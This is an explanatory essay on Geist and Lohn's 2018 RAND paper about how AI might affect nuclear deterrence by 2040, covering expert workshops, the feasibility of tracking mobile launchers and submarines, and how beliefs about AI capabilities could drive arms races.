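# Geist and Lohn's RAND paper on how artificial intelligence might affect the risk of nuclear war

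## What did Geist and Lohn argue, and on what evidence?

The RAND Corporation, a non-profit American research organisation, published Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's short paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* in April 2018. It is about how artificial intelligence (AI) might, by 2040, affect the threats of retaliation that discourage nuclear-armed states from attacking one another. Geist and Lohn conclude that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it works imperfectly and never controls a weapon, but that it could also make nuclear war less likely in favourable conditions.

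Geist is a historian of Russia who specialises in nuclear security. Lohn is an electrical engineer who worked at RAND mainly on AI and cyber security. Their paper was one of the first three studies in Security 2040, a RAND initiative on the risks of new technologies over the coming decades. The other two, which RAND describes in its brochure *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*, dealt with 3D printing and the increasing pace of events. RAND paid for the work from donations and its own operating income.

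### Deterrence and the three kinds of stability

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by threatening to retaliate. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union came to live with mutual assured destruction, in which retaliation for any all-out attack would leave both societies in ruins. Geist and Lohn describe this as a condition both governments hoped to escape, rather than a strategy.

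Creating that condition takes more than owning nuclear weapons. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with devastating force. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Many commentators at the time believed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the odds of one of those bombers surviving a massed attack at about one in a million, even if its owner had dispersed and sheltered the force. He listed six hurdles for a second-strike force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its target.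 Geist and Lohn's two main worries about AI concern survival and the decision to retaliate.

Allies complicate deterrence. If the United States had relied on the threat of mutual destruction alone, a Soviet invasion of western Europe would have left it to choose between surrender and all-out nuclear war. American strategists therefore planned retaliation scaled to the provocation, and built a huge arsenal to convince their allies that they would carry out these plans. The size of that arsenal then persuaded Soviet leaders that the Americans might be preparing a first strike. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, a summary for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lohn and Geist (2018) add that the problem is worse with nine nuclear-armed states in overlapping rivalries. China has to consider the United States, Russia and India at once.

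Strategists use the term strategic stability for a condition in which nuclear rivals have no significant incentive to act provocatively. Geist and Lohn divide it into three kinds by timescale:

- First-strike stability exists when no state can attack out of the blue without expecting devastating retaliation.
- Crisis stability exists when nothing pushes rivals already in a confrontation to escalate.
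- Arms race stability exists when no side has an exploitable military inequality that drives a build-up.

A government that improves one of these can damage another. The surest way to discourage a surprise attack is to promise a large, automatic retaliation. That promise is dangerous in a crisis, because leaders moving nuclear forces to show resolve may misread each other, and because warning systems fail. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. A state with a policy of launch under attack, which means firing its missiles on warning, before the incoming weapons land, has very little time to discover such a mistake. Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, also examined how two rational players could each grow more likely to attack merely because each fears what the other fears.

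James Acton divides strategic stability differently in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), where he observes that advocates of the concept have never agreed on a definition. He uses "first-strike stability" for the technical balance between two forces and treats it as a necessary condition of crisis stability. He also regards arms races and crisis escalation as the same process at different speeds, in which a state changes its forces, over years or within minutes, because it fears that a rival might use nuclear weapons first. On this view, the conflict that Geist and Lohn describe seems less inevitable. Forces that can survive an attack serve both aims because the state that has them can wait before retaliating. The conflict becomes acute when a state doubts that its forces would survive and tries to make retaliation certain by making it fast. Geist and Lohn expect AI to increase that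 doubt.

### Three workshops in 2017

RAND held the first workshop on 1 May 2017 in Santa Monica. Many of its 16 participants were RAND researchers in nuclear or AI-related fields. The organisers assumed that the future political order was easier to predict than the future of AI, so they started from four conflicts. In the first, the New START arms treaty collapses and Russia gains a significant lead in strategic weapons by the early 2030s. In the second, China reaches nuclear parity with the United States and Russia. In the third, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. In the fourth, a collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China.

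Participants filled in the details of each side's forces and looked for places where a nuclear state might want AI. They assumed that the weapons of 2040 would resemble those already in development, because armed forces acquire weapons slowly compared with the pace of AI development. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably be destabilising in a standoff. They also supposed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising countermeasure.

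The second workshop, in San Francisco on 25 May, had the most AI expertise. Of its 19 participants, seven identified their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. They included prominent AI researchers and nuclear-weapon experts from the national laboratories. A subgroup dominated by nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could track and target the forces that a state keeps for retaliation. Another subgroup disagreed. It included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from real examples. This subgroup held that most machine-learning methods are inherently open to such manipulation, so a state could use it to hide its launchers. Participants also disagreed about decision support systems, software that advises human decision-makers without controlling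 weapons. Some wanted nuclear decisions kept under strictly human control, and others called that unrealistic.

RAND then put these problems to policy practitioners in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. Eight of the 15 participants worked on nuclear issues and five on AI, mostly on the policy side; two knew military procurement. Some came from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau. To thwart an adversary's tracking system, they proposed attacking its sensors and communications rather than its AI. They reached no consensus on the fakery that had impressed the San Francisco group. Geist and Lohn suggest this may be because few of them knew the technique. They saw many vulnerabilities in America's own plans for new missiles, submarines and bombers, but no obviously better alternative.

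Participants at both later meetings discussed arms control for AI, but few supported it. Those in San Francisco seemed to agree that the treaties and norms that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons could not be copied for AI, because the technologies are too different. They looked instead for something physical to control. A system for tracking launchers needs sensor platforms, which inspectors could monitor. For AI in general, they considered data, talent and computing hardware. Several AI researchers expected the shortage of talent to pass and training data to matter less as simulations improved, which would leave hardware as the limit. Only a few factories made components such as graphics processing units, the chips on which much AI runs. These researchers thought a control regime might start there, but many others were sceptical.

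In Arlington, most participants doubted that controlling AI was feasible or desirable. Many thought it impossible in practice, or possible only through extreme measures such as interning AI researchers. That objection is much stronger against controlling what people know than against controlling chip factories, and Geist and Lohn do not record why the San Francisco sceptics rejected factory controls. Participants were more favourable to using AI for arms control, for instance to verify treaties. One subgroup imagined an AI system that would serve as the arms control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input.

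### Four futures and three camps

How much this matters depends on how far AI advances. Geist and Lohn found four schools of thought on that question and could not rigorously justify choosing one over the others. One expects superintelligence, meaning machines whose intelligence humans could not hope to match. Another expects a "limited breakout", a sudden jump after which AI would still be inferior to humans in at least some respects. This might happen if software rewrote itself until it reached the limits of its hardware. A third expects continuous, incremental progress, which Geist and Lohn call arguably the most plausible reading of the trends they saw. A few participants thought that progress might level off once current techniques matured.

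Geist and Lohn set aside two extreme scenarios, stagnation and superintelligence. They argue that stagnation would leave the nuclear balance much as it is, and that superintelligence would make nuclear strategy a side issue, since a benevolent one would prevent nuclear war and a malevolent one would have many other ways to destroy humanity. They also report that most AI experts, as of 2017, regarded superintelligence as neither imminent nor inevitable. They treat the two remaining scenarios, limited breakout and incremental progress, as nearly the same by 2040, because both lead to AI that is very capable but still makes mistakes. Their case for setting aside stagnation is weaker than it first looks, because they concede that AI might plateau only after considerable progress and would then raise many of the same problems.

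Within this middle range they sort expert opinion into three camps.

**Complacents** think the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance are too hard for AI. They expect data to be too scarce and decoys too good, even in 2040. Some would add that judging when to escalate is such a broad problem that a machine that could do it better than people could do everything else better too.

**Alarmists** think that AI will expose existing nuclear forces or otherwise upset the nuclear balance. Some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm, and a few had worked on earlier attempts to do so and were troubled by how badly the results performed.

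**Subversionists** focus on subversion, an adversary's deliberate misleading or corruption of an AI system. Subversion can be stabilising, because a state that knows how to fool its rival's tracking system can trust its own forces again, but a state that thinks it can blind its rival's warning system may be tempted to strike first.

Much of the Alarmists' case holds even if the Complacents are right about the engineering, which is what the two groups seem to disagree about. An AI system that cannot really find missile launchers may still frighten the state that owns the launchers. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, an article on the RAND paper, describes an exchange between professions in which AI experts doubted the technology and nuclear strategists replied that an adversary need only believe in it. The paper itself describes disagreement within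 each profession as well as between them.

### The argument and its support

Laid out as premises, the central argument runs as follows.

1. Nuclear deterrence rests on each state's confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike.
2. AI may improve a rival's ability to track and target the forces that would retaliate.
3. Belief in such a capability is enough to destabilise. A state that thinks its forces are exposed may build more weapons, adopt launch under attack or strike first in a crisis, whether or not the capability works.
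4. AI advice to leaders opens a second route to error, because leaders may trust it too much and adversaries may subvert it.
5. So even modest progress in AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by 2040.

Premise 3 matters most, because it lets the conclusion hold even if progress is modest. Geist and Lohn support it with precedents. They say missile defence destabilised the arms race without being a viable technology, and they read Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as a reaction to fears about American capabilities. Premises 2 and 4 may be linked. Horowitz (2026) judges in the *Texas National Security Review* that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. If he is right, better tracking would not only frighten a state but also push it towards riskier uses of AI.

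The step to premise 5 is weaker than the others because instability is not the same as war. Acton, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, stresses that crisis instability leads to war only in combination with a political conflict. Geist and Lohn's premises therefore support the claim that AI could make a given crisis more dangerous. How much that adds to the yearly risk depends on how often such crises occur, which they do not estimate. Politics and rearmament have worsened that outlook. In the United States Institute of Peace's *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025), a bipartisan study group found war between major powers "increasingly likely".

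The evidence from the workshops is structured opinion from small groups of experts. Participants agreed that AI has significant potential to undermine nuclear stability by 2040, but not on how or why. Their conclusion may hold even if one of the arguments for it fails, but some of the arguments are incompatible. An expert who fears that AI will find the launchers and one who thinks that cheap fakery will hide them cannot both be right about the same system. Defense One's 2018 headline, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, is accurate, but it omits how little else the experts agreed on.

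Geist and Lohn report participants' views with phrases such as "seemed to agree" and "many", without probabilities or vote counts. The participants are unnamed under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not who said it, so outsiders cannot check the mix of views. Geist and Lohn warn that the AI experts who came were probably more interested in AI safety than is typical of their field, so the Complacent view may have been underrepresented. The design may also have biased the discussion. All four opening scenarios involved worsening conflict between nuclear rivals, and the Arlington group took its problems from the earlier meetings, so its concern is not independent confirmation. Geist and Lohn mention no Russian or Chinese participants, although premise 3 is largely about what Moscow and Beijing believe. They rely on Russia's military press for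 evidence of Russian fears.

Geist and Lohn had firmer evidence than conversation for premise 2, the claim that AI might expose missile launchers that survive by moving. They used an unpublished RAND model of how many warheads an attacker would need to destroy one of these launchers.

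## Could AI let a country find and destroy its rival's retaliatory weapons?

Missile silos are fixed in place and hard to hide, so once missiles became accurate enough to hit them, the United States, Russia and China put some of their nuclear weapons where an attacker would struggle to find them. All three use submarines. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, which are road or rail vehicles that carry and fire a nuclear missile. Attacking such weapons is a form of counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities.

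The attacker must detect an object, identify it as a launcher and not a lorry or a decoy, track it as it moves, and strike before it has gone too far. It must do this to almost every launcher and submarine at about the same time, since a few survivors could still destroy cities. An attacker that loses track of a launcher can try to bombard the whole area where it might be, but Geist and Lohn consider that practical only if intelligence has already narrowed down the area.

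In the late 1980s, American researchers tried to use AI to help target Soviet mobile launchers. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment used expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, to turn reconnaissance data into attack plans. Crewed B-2 bombers would have carried out the plans, and the software would have had no control over weapons. The AI of the period struggled with such tasks. Machine vision has since become far better at reading images and combining data from different sensors, so Geist and Lohn thought the idea might become practical.

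### The launcher calculation

Even an attacker that knows exactly where a launcher is must allow for the distance it can drive before the weapon lands. The RAND model, by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, combined that movement with the limits of sensors and image processing, and with the speed and destructive radius of various weapons. In the model, an attacker using ballistic missiles with a flight time of ten minutes would need three W88 warheads (475 kilotons each) or five of the smaller W76 warheads (100 kilotons each) per launcher. An attacker firing nuclear cruise missiles from nearby would need one or two per launcher. Attacking a force of 100 launchers with ballistic missiles would therefore take 300 W88s or 500 W76s.

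A simple example, not taken from the RAND paper, shows why flight time matters so much. A launcher moving at 36 km/h can be anywhere within 6 km of its starting point after ten minutes. If each weapon destroys launchers within 3 km of where it explodes, the attacker needs seven to cover that circle, one in the middle and six around it. After five minutes the launcher can have moved only 3 km, and one weapon is enough. In general, the attacker needs at least (*vt*/*r*)² weapons, where *v* is the launcher's speed, *t* is the flight time and *r* is the destructive radius, and overlap between the circles pushes the number higher. A 20-minute flight would take at least 16 weapons and a 30-minute flight at least 36. The example assumes that the launcher can drive in any direction, and the attacker would need far fewer weapons if it were confined to a single road.

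AI can shorten the delay between a sighting and a launch, but the launcher keeps driving while the missile is in flight. Steering the missile towards an updated position would help more. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information in flight, for fear that an enemy would interfere with it. They put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, well above RAND's figure of ten. Their estimate of the warheads needed for each launcher is therefore higher than RAND's, at several to a dozen if the launcher is on one road and several dozen if it can use many roads or leave them.

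Fetter and Sankaran say that cruise missiles launched from aircraft or submarines would take hours to reach nuclear targets inside Russia or China. At a typical speed of about 900 km/h, a cruise missile covers only 75 km in five minutes. To hit a rival's missile launcher that quickly, the attacker would have to fire from inside the rival's airspace, unless the launcher was close to a border or coast.

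Geist and Lohn infer that if an attacker needs weapons close by, verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance could protect the launchers, even against sophisticated tracking. They also warn that moving such weapons close in a crisis could provoke a war that neither side wants. The inference seems sound for bases and ground launchers, which inspectors can see, but it is weaker for submarines and stealth aircraft, which are designed to approach unseen. Because the model is unpublished, outsiders cannot check its assumptions about, for instance, how fast a launcher moves or how much warning its crew receives.

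### The case that hiding is failing

Hiding retaliatory weapons may not protect them as well as strategists assume. Long and Green (2015) use declassified histories and other open sources to argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles far better than most analysts believed.

Geist and Lohn's strongest evidence comes from the tracking of submarines. A network of underwater microphones picked up Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away, and American submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. They followed so closely that they collided with Soviet submarines at least three times in 1970. Later in the decade, the Soviet Union made its submarines somewhat safer by building longer-range missiles, which let the submarines stay in defended waters near home.

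There is less evidence about weapons on land. In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile launchers. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them, which could still have left a quarter to half of the missiles intact. Long and Green think that radio intercepts helped, because a launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and the people in the convoy may radio one another. But satellites could probably locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, and censors have blacked out the two pages that describe what the agency achieved.

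Sceptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers produced no confirmed kill. Long and Green reply that the Americans had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places in advance, that a nuclear warhead needs a less exact location than a conventional bomb, and that the Iraqis communicated by landline and courier. But a nuclear state that fears interception could also use landlines and couriers, although its orders would travel more slowly. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

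*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) adds AI to the argument. Cold War satellites passed over a target only occasionally. Bracken expects many kinds of sensor, including drones, satellites, tracked phones, hacked computers and human informers, to "touch" the same target repeatedly without its owner noticing. The breakthrough would come from using them together, with AI aiming them, finding the target in their data and passing it to a weapon. He concludes that a plausible first-strike threat is returning for the first time since the 1980s.

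Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, expected in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that the major nuclear powers would all lose the ability to conceal their retaliatory forces at about the same time, 20 to 25 years later. Mobile missiles would be the first to become hard to hide, because satellites would pass over the same spot several times a day and AI would sort the images. She had long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, but she became less sure as progress was made in quantum sensors, which measure very faint magnetic and other signals. Her forecast assumes that every major power keeps up in the technology race, and it covers sensors in much more detail than the countermeasures a country might use against them.

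### What sensors and software can actually do

Fetter and Sankaran quantify the steps in this chain and are more sceptical. Camera satellites need daylight and clear skies, which coincide over land about 30 per cent of the time, so persistent tracking requires radar. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which costs policies for the American legislature, studied a fleet of 21 radar satellites. The fleet would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It would have imaged a given area at a resolution of one metre only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, at roughly $1 billion for each extra one.

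Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, and Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. But each covers ground about 100 times more slowly than the larger satellites in the 2007 study. Matching the coverage of one larger satellite would take about a hundred small ones, costing $0.5–1 billion, so the overall saving is smaller than the drop in price per satellite.

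In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald (2021) simulated the whole task for space-based radar, from detecting a launcher to covering its possible locations with warheads. He found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that the hiding side could defeat the system with cheap or readily available countermeasures. He concluded that such radar was unlikely to upset strategic stability.

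Identification may be harder than detection because launchers are so rare. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software which mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. (The figure implies about a million other vehicles per launcher.) An attacker firing three W88 warheads at each target would need about 300 to be sure of destroying one missile. The owner can also disguise its launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that looked from outside like one of the hundreds of thousands of ordinary articulated lorries on its roads.

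Software can also fail without showing it. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American Air Force program that had learned to recognise a single missile seen at a slant. When testers gave it several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. Reports of that test date from 2021, and AI has improved enormously since, so the test is better evidence that this kind of error can happen than of how often today's systems would make it. Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2020 study that judged further progress in deep learning unsustainable because of its computing costs, but progress since then has been rapid. Better models still don't give an attacker practice against real countermeasures. A state may keep its best ones out of peacetime exercises, so the attacker would first meet them during the attack.

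Bracken's supporters have a good answer to the false-target problem: combine sensors. Suppose that radar and radio intercepts each mistook one lorry in 10,000 for a launcher, and that their errors were unrelated. Both would mistake the same lorry only once in 100 million, which would eliminate nearly all the false targets. This is also a fair objection to MacDonald's thesis, which examines only radar. However, combining sensors fails if the hiding side builds decoys that fool both at once, and an attacker that requires both signals will miss any launcher that has its radio off.

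The size of the ocean makes submarines hard to find. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 cm, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. Fetter and Sankaran say that a submarine at a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 5 knots raises no detectable waves. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying in range of Russia. Even if quantum magnetic sensors could detect submarines 5 km away, which would be a large advance, covering this area continuously would take millions of floating platforms. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft or 100,000 underwater drones. The sensors would be more useful in a narrow strait, or for following a submarine already found by other means, though its crew could release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys.

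### Why Geist came to favour the hider

Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI will help the side hiding weapons more than the side looking for them. Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and gives two reasons why more sensors would not solve the attacker's problem.

The first is unreliable data. Sensors break, and enemies plant false information. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to discount, and that theory has to come from outside the data, because any data used to build it would be just as suspect. In a 2023 radio interview about the book, published by the American station KBIA, Geist said that nobody can make up for missing knowledge by buying a bigger computer.

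Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Many different situations on the ground could produce the same sensor readings. More data rules some of them out, but the work of cross-checking it all grows faster than computing power. For example, if each of 40 vehicles could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a trillion possible combinations, and each additional vehicle doubles the number. An attacker with only minutes to act would not get an answer in time.

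The country hiding its weapons can adapt too. It knows its own launchers better than any attacker can, and it can test countermeasures against simulated attacks before it needs them. When radar exposed bombers, air forces responded with jamming, clouds of reflective strips and low flying. Geist expects AI to be most useful for countermeasures of this kind. He uses the term "fog-of-war machines" for systems that would feed an enemy's sensors a convincing false picture, and in the interview he named deception as the development that should most concern people. His view is close to that of the Subversionists at the 2017 workshops, except that the deception he describes targets everything the attacker sees, not just flaws in its software.

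Lin admires the book but doubts that the complexity argument settles the matter. Complexity results describe the worst case, which may never arise in practice if designers know enough about the problem. For example, they may know where mobile launchers can go. Long and Green point out that the Soviet SS-25 missile weighed more than 100 tons, so only certain roads and areas could support it. Lin also notes that an approximate answer may be good enough and can need far less computing than the best one.

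Lin's second point is more useful to an ordinary commander than to someone planning a first strike. A method guaranteed to do at least half as well as the best possible one might find only 50 of 100 launchers, and the other 50 would retaliate. The first point is stronger, but the hider has some influence over which cases arise and will try to make them hard for the searcher. Neither point addresses the problem of unreliable data, so that problem is the stronger half of Geist's argument.

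### What a large lead in AI would change

Most of these obstacles are matters of cost and effort, and a large lead in AI might greatly reduce both. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender has to spend far more than the attacker. The advantage shifts to the defender if the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The leading country could then afford huge fleets of satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A tenfold cut would bring the cost of MacDonald's radar system down to a few tens of billions of dollars.

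According to Pimpale, the attacker would have to do all of this at once: keep the rival from firing on warning, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy every silo, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks better accuracy might weaken the taboo, because it would allow smaller warheads that could cut the deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

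Pimpale's factor of ten is hard to reach from his own evidence. In the accounts he cites from the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated both costs, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the remaining production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies in part that components are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. For example, an instrument that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That may hold for specialised electronics, but his forecast assumes no progress in robotics, so people would still do the welding and assembly.

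Cheaper hardware also doesn't remove every physical limit on finding submarines. Pimpale relies partly on radar to spot the wakes of moving submarines, which Fetter and Sankaran think is impossible if the submarine is slow and deep. He also relies on satellite lasers, which could reach submarines down to 200 metres, but only in clear weather. He accepts that underwater drones would have to do the continuous tracking.

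His scenario therefore requires a large lead that lasts long enough to build all this and that the rival fails to offset in the meantime. Pimpale considers several responses, including more missiles, sabotage of the leader's AI and a treaty, and thinks that if the rival waits too long, each would be too expensive, too late or unattractive to the leader. He says little about decoys, camouflage and radio silence, which are the cheapest responses and need no advanced AI. For Russia and China, these probably make a disarming strike infeasible unless the leader's AI can also see through deception.

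Smaller nuclear states are more vulnerable to such an attack. A launcher in North Korea has far less territory to hide in than one in Russia, and an attacker could fire from much closer. Long and Green report that an American stealth drone, the RQ-170, had already flown undetected over Pakistan and Iran, though one crashed in Iran in 2011. Bracken found that Pakistan and North Korea were slow to grasp how exposed their missiles were becoming.

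## Can AI raise the risk of war if it only seems to work?

Russia and China can probably keep enough of their retaliatory weapons hidden for now, but this reassures them only if they believe it. Geist and Lohn therefore emphasize what a rival thinks a tracking system can do. They suggest that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already works.

### From belief to danger

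Governments can't be sure of each other's intentions. Even if American leaders had no plan to attack Russia's launchers, Russian leaders would have to consider what the Americans could do with a system that found those launchers. Fear of an attack could push Russian leaders to build more weapons, adopt a policy of launching under attack, or strike first.

A state that feels exposed might also make concessions without being threatened. Geist and Lohn cite the American naval strategist Alfred Mahan, who thought that force works best when everyone knows about it but nobody brandishes it. The prospect of such concessions gives governments a reason to pursue tracking of a rival's nuclear forces despite the technical difficulties, and perhaps to exaggerate their progress. The pressure on the rival is greater if the attacker could destroy those forces with conventional weapons, because a conventional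 threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one.

Firing first is the most dangerous of these responses, but also the hardest to justify. A rough calculation, which Geist and Lohn do not make, shows why. Suppose a state would suffer a loss *L* if its rival attacked first, and a loss *F* if it fired first and its rival retaliated. If the probability of an attack is *p*, the average loss from waiting is *pL*. Firing first leads to a loss of *F* for certain, so it makes sense only if *p* is greater than *F*/*L*. Against a rival with submarines at sea, *F* is nearly as large as *L*. If it were 90 per cent as large, the state would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming.

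Belief in tracking raises *p* because the state now thinks its rival might expect to get away with an attack. But it would rarely raise *p* that far. Frightened leaders may misjudge the odds, or hope that a limited nuclear strike would end the war. Launch under attack avoids that gamble but leaves the state exposed to false alarms.

Geist and Lohn argue that a system that nearly works might be worse than one that does, because it increases uncertainty. The two sides could easily disagree about how well it works, so that the owner presses its advantage while the rival sees no need to back down. That makes a misjudged crisis more likely. But this comparison is the least convincing part of their argument, because a system that really worked would remove the threat of retaliation altogether, which seems a greater danger.

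### How sure would an attacker have to be?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. In a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, they pointed out that an attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike, and that one surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. Lalwani doubted that a president would believe an AI system had located all of China's weapons.

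Geist and Lohn still expect arms races. An attacker needs to be nearly certain of success before striking, but a defender needs only a modest doubt about its safety to start taking precautions. AI that tracks missile launchers well enough to worry the defender, but not well enough to make the attacker nearly certain, could cause a build-up without tempting anyone to strike. Some of the precautions are themselves risky. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing its communications may let lower-ranking officers decide to launch.

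Winter-Levy acknowledged that some strategists set a lower threshold for attacking. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer hit American cities. On that view, losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who already thought war was unavoidable might therefore attack relying on a system that found most but not all of the launchers.

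Winter-Levy also noted that rivals could see new interceptors or fleets of underwater sensors, but might not notice better software for analysing data that the United States already collects. A real breakthrough could therefore leave a rival vulnerable for a time without its knowing. A rival that can't see the software also seems unable to rule out a breakthrough when none has happened. This is a good reason to think that beliefs about an opponent's capabilities have stronger effects for AI than for older military technology.

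David Allison (2022), in *Emerging Challenges to Strategic Stability*, describes a survey experiment which suggests that people become more willing to support a first strike as they grow more confident that it will succeed. He gave respondents a series of scenarios about an escalating war with North Korea, in which a nuclear strike on its arsenal became more and more likely to succeed. Of the 43 per cent who reported a belief in the nuclear taboo, 63 per cent came to support the strike as the odds improved. Support across the whole sample reached 78 per cent when success was essentially certain. If the 63 per cent figure also refers to that final scenario, about 89 per cent of those who did not report a belief in the taboo supported the strike.

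Allison gives no sample size. Respondents who see the odds rise from one scenario to the next may also guess that he expects them to change their minds. More importantly, he told them how likely the strike was to succeed, whereas a president would have to decide whether to believe the estimate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the taboo may not restrain people who are confident of success, but it doesn't show that AI would make leaders confident.

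Later experiments partly support him. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on surveys of nearly 3,000 people in the United States, found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rose. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, varied civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon separately. Peace Research Center Prague's summary of that experiment, *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, reports that respondents preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians even when these were less likely to succeed. The type of weapon also mattered when deaths and effectiveness were equal, so people consider more than the odds of success.

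### What Russia's weapons show

Geist and Lohn's most vivid evidence is Status-6, now called Poseidon. Russian television showed a diagram of it in November 2015, which most Western observers thought was a deliberate leak. The diagram was of a nuclear-powered underwater drone, 1.6 metres across, with a range of up to 10,000 km. A submarine would release it in the Arctic, and it would cross the ocean to destroy a target on the American coast. Because radio works poorly under water, the drone would have to steer itself past American defences, and the Russian press reported that it used AI to do so.

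AI helps to explain how Russia could build its underwater drone, but missile defence better explains why Russia wanted one. The drone can pass beneath any interceptor. It does little to solve the problem of tracking, because a rival that could find Russia's missile submarines could probably also find the submarines that carry the drone. Geist and Lohn list American missile defences as well as counterforce weapons among Russia's fears, and they quote Vladimir Putin's 2012 promise of an "asymmetric" response to missile defence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, also describe Russia's underwater drones as a way round missile defences. They wrote in August 2026 that Russia was still developing them.

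The Sarmat, a large Russian silo-based missile with several warheads, fits the fear that mobile launchers can be tracked better. Around 2000, Russia planned to scrap its heavy silo missiles and rely on mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn think that Russian leaders then lost confidence in the launchers and turned to launch under attack. Western strategists dislike heavy silo missiles because they are well suited to a first strike and easy to destroy in one. Russia also planned a defence system called Mozyr, which would make incoming warheads explode slightly away from the silo.

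There are also more ordinary explanations for the Sarmat. Associated Press' *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026) notes that Russia built it to replace the ageing Soviet Voyevoda missile. The Kremlin first promised it for 2020, so the decision to build it probably came before machine vision seemed much of a threat to launchers. Precision weapons and satellites had already given Russia reason to worry.

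Russia has been slow to field the Sarmat missile. Kyiv Post's *Putin Claims Successful Test of 'Doomsday' Sarmat Missile After Years of Failures* recounts a first claimed success in 2022, an explosion inside a silo in September 2024, and Putin's admission in October 2025 that the missile was still not on combat duty. A second successful test followed on 12 May 2026. Liang's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (2026) reported that Russia aimed to deploy the first regiment by the end of the year.

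Missile defence is the strongest of the three precedents. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a shield that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Soviet Union developed missiles to defeat it. The United States still has no such shield. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that even a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even so, Russia has kept designing weapons to get past American defences.

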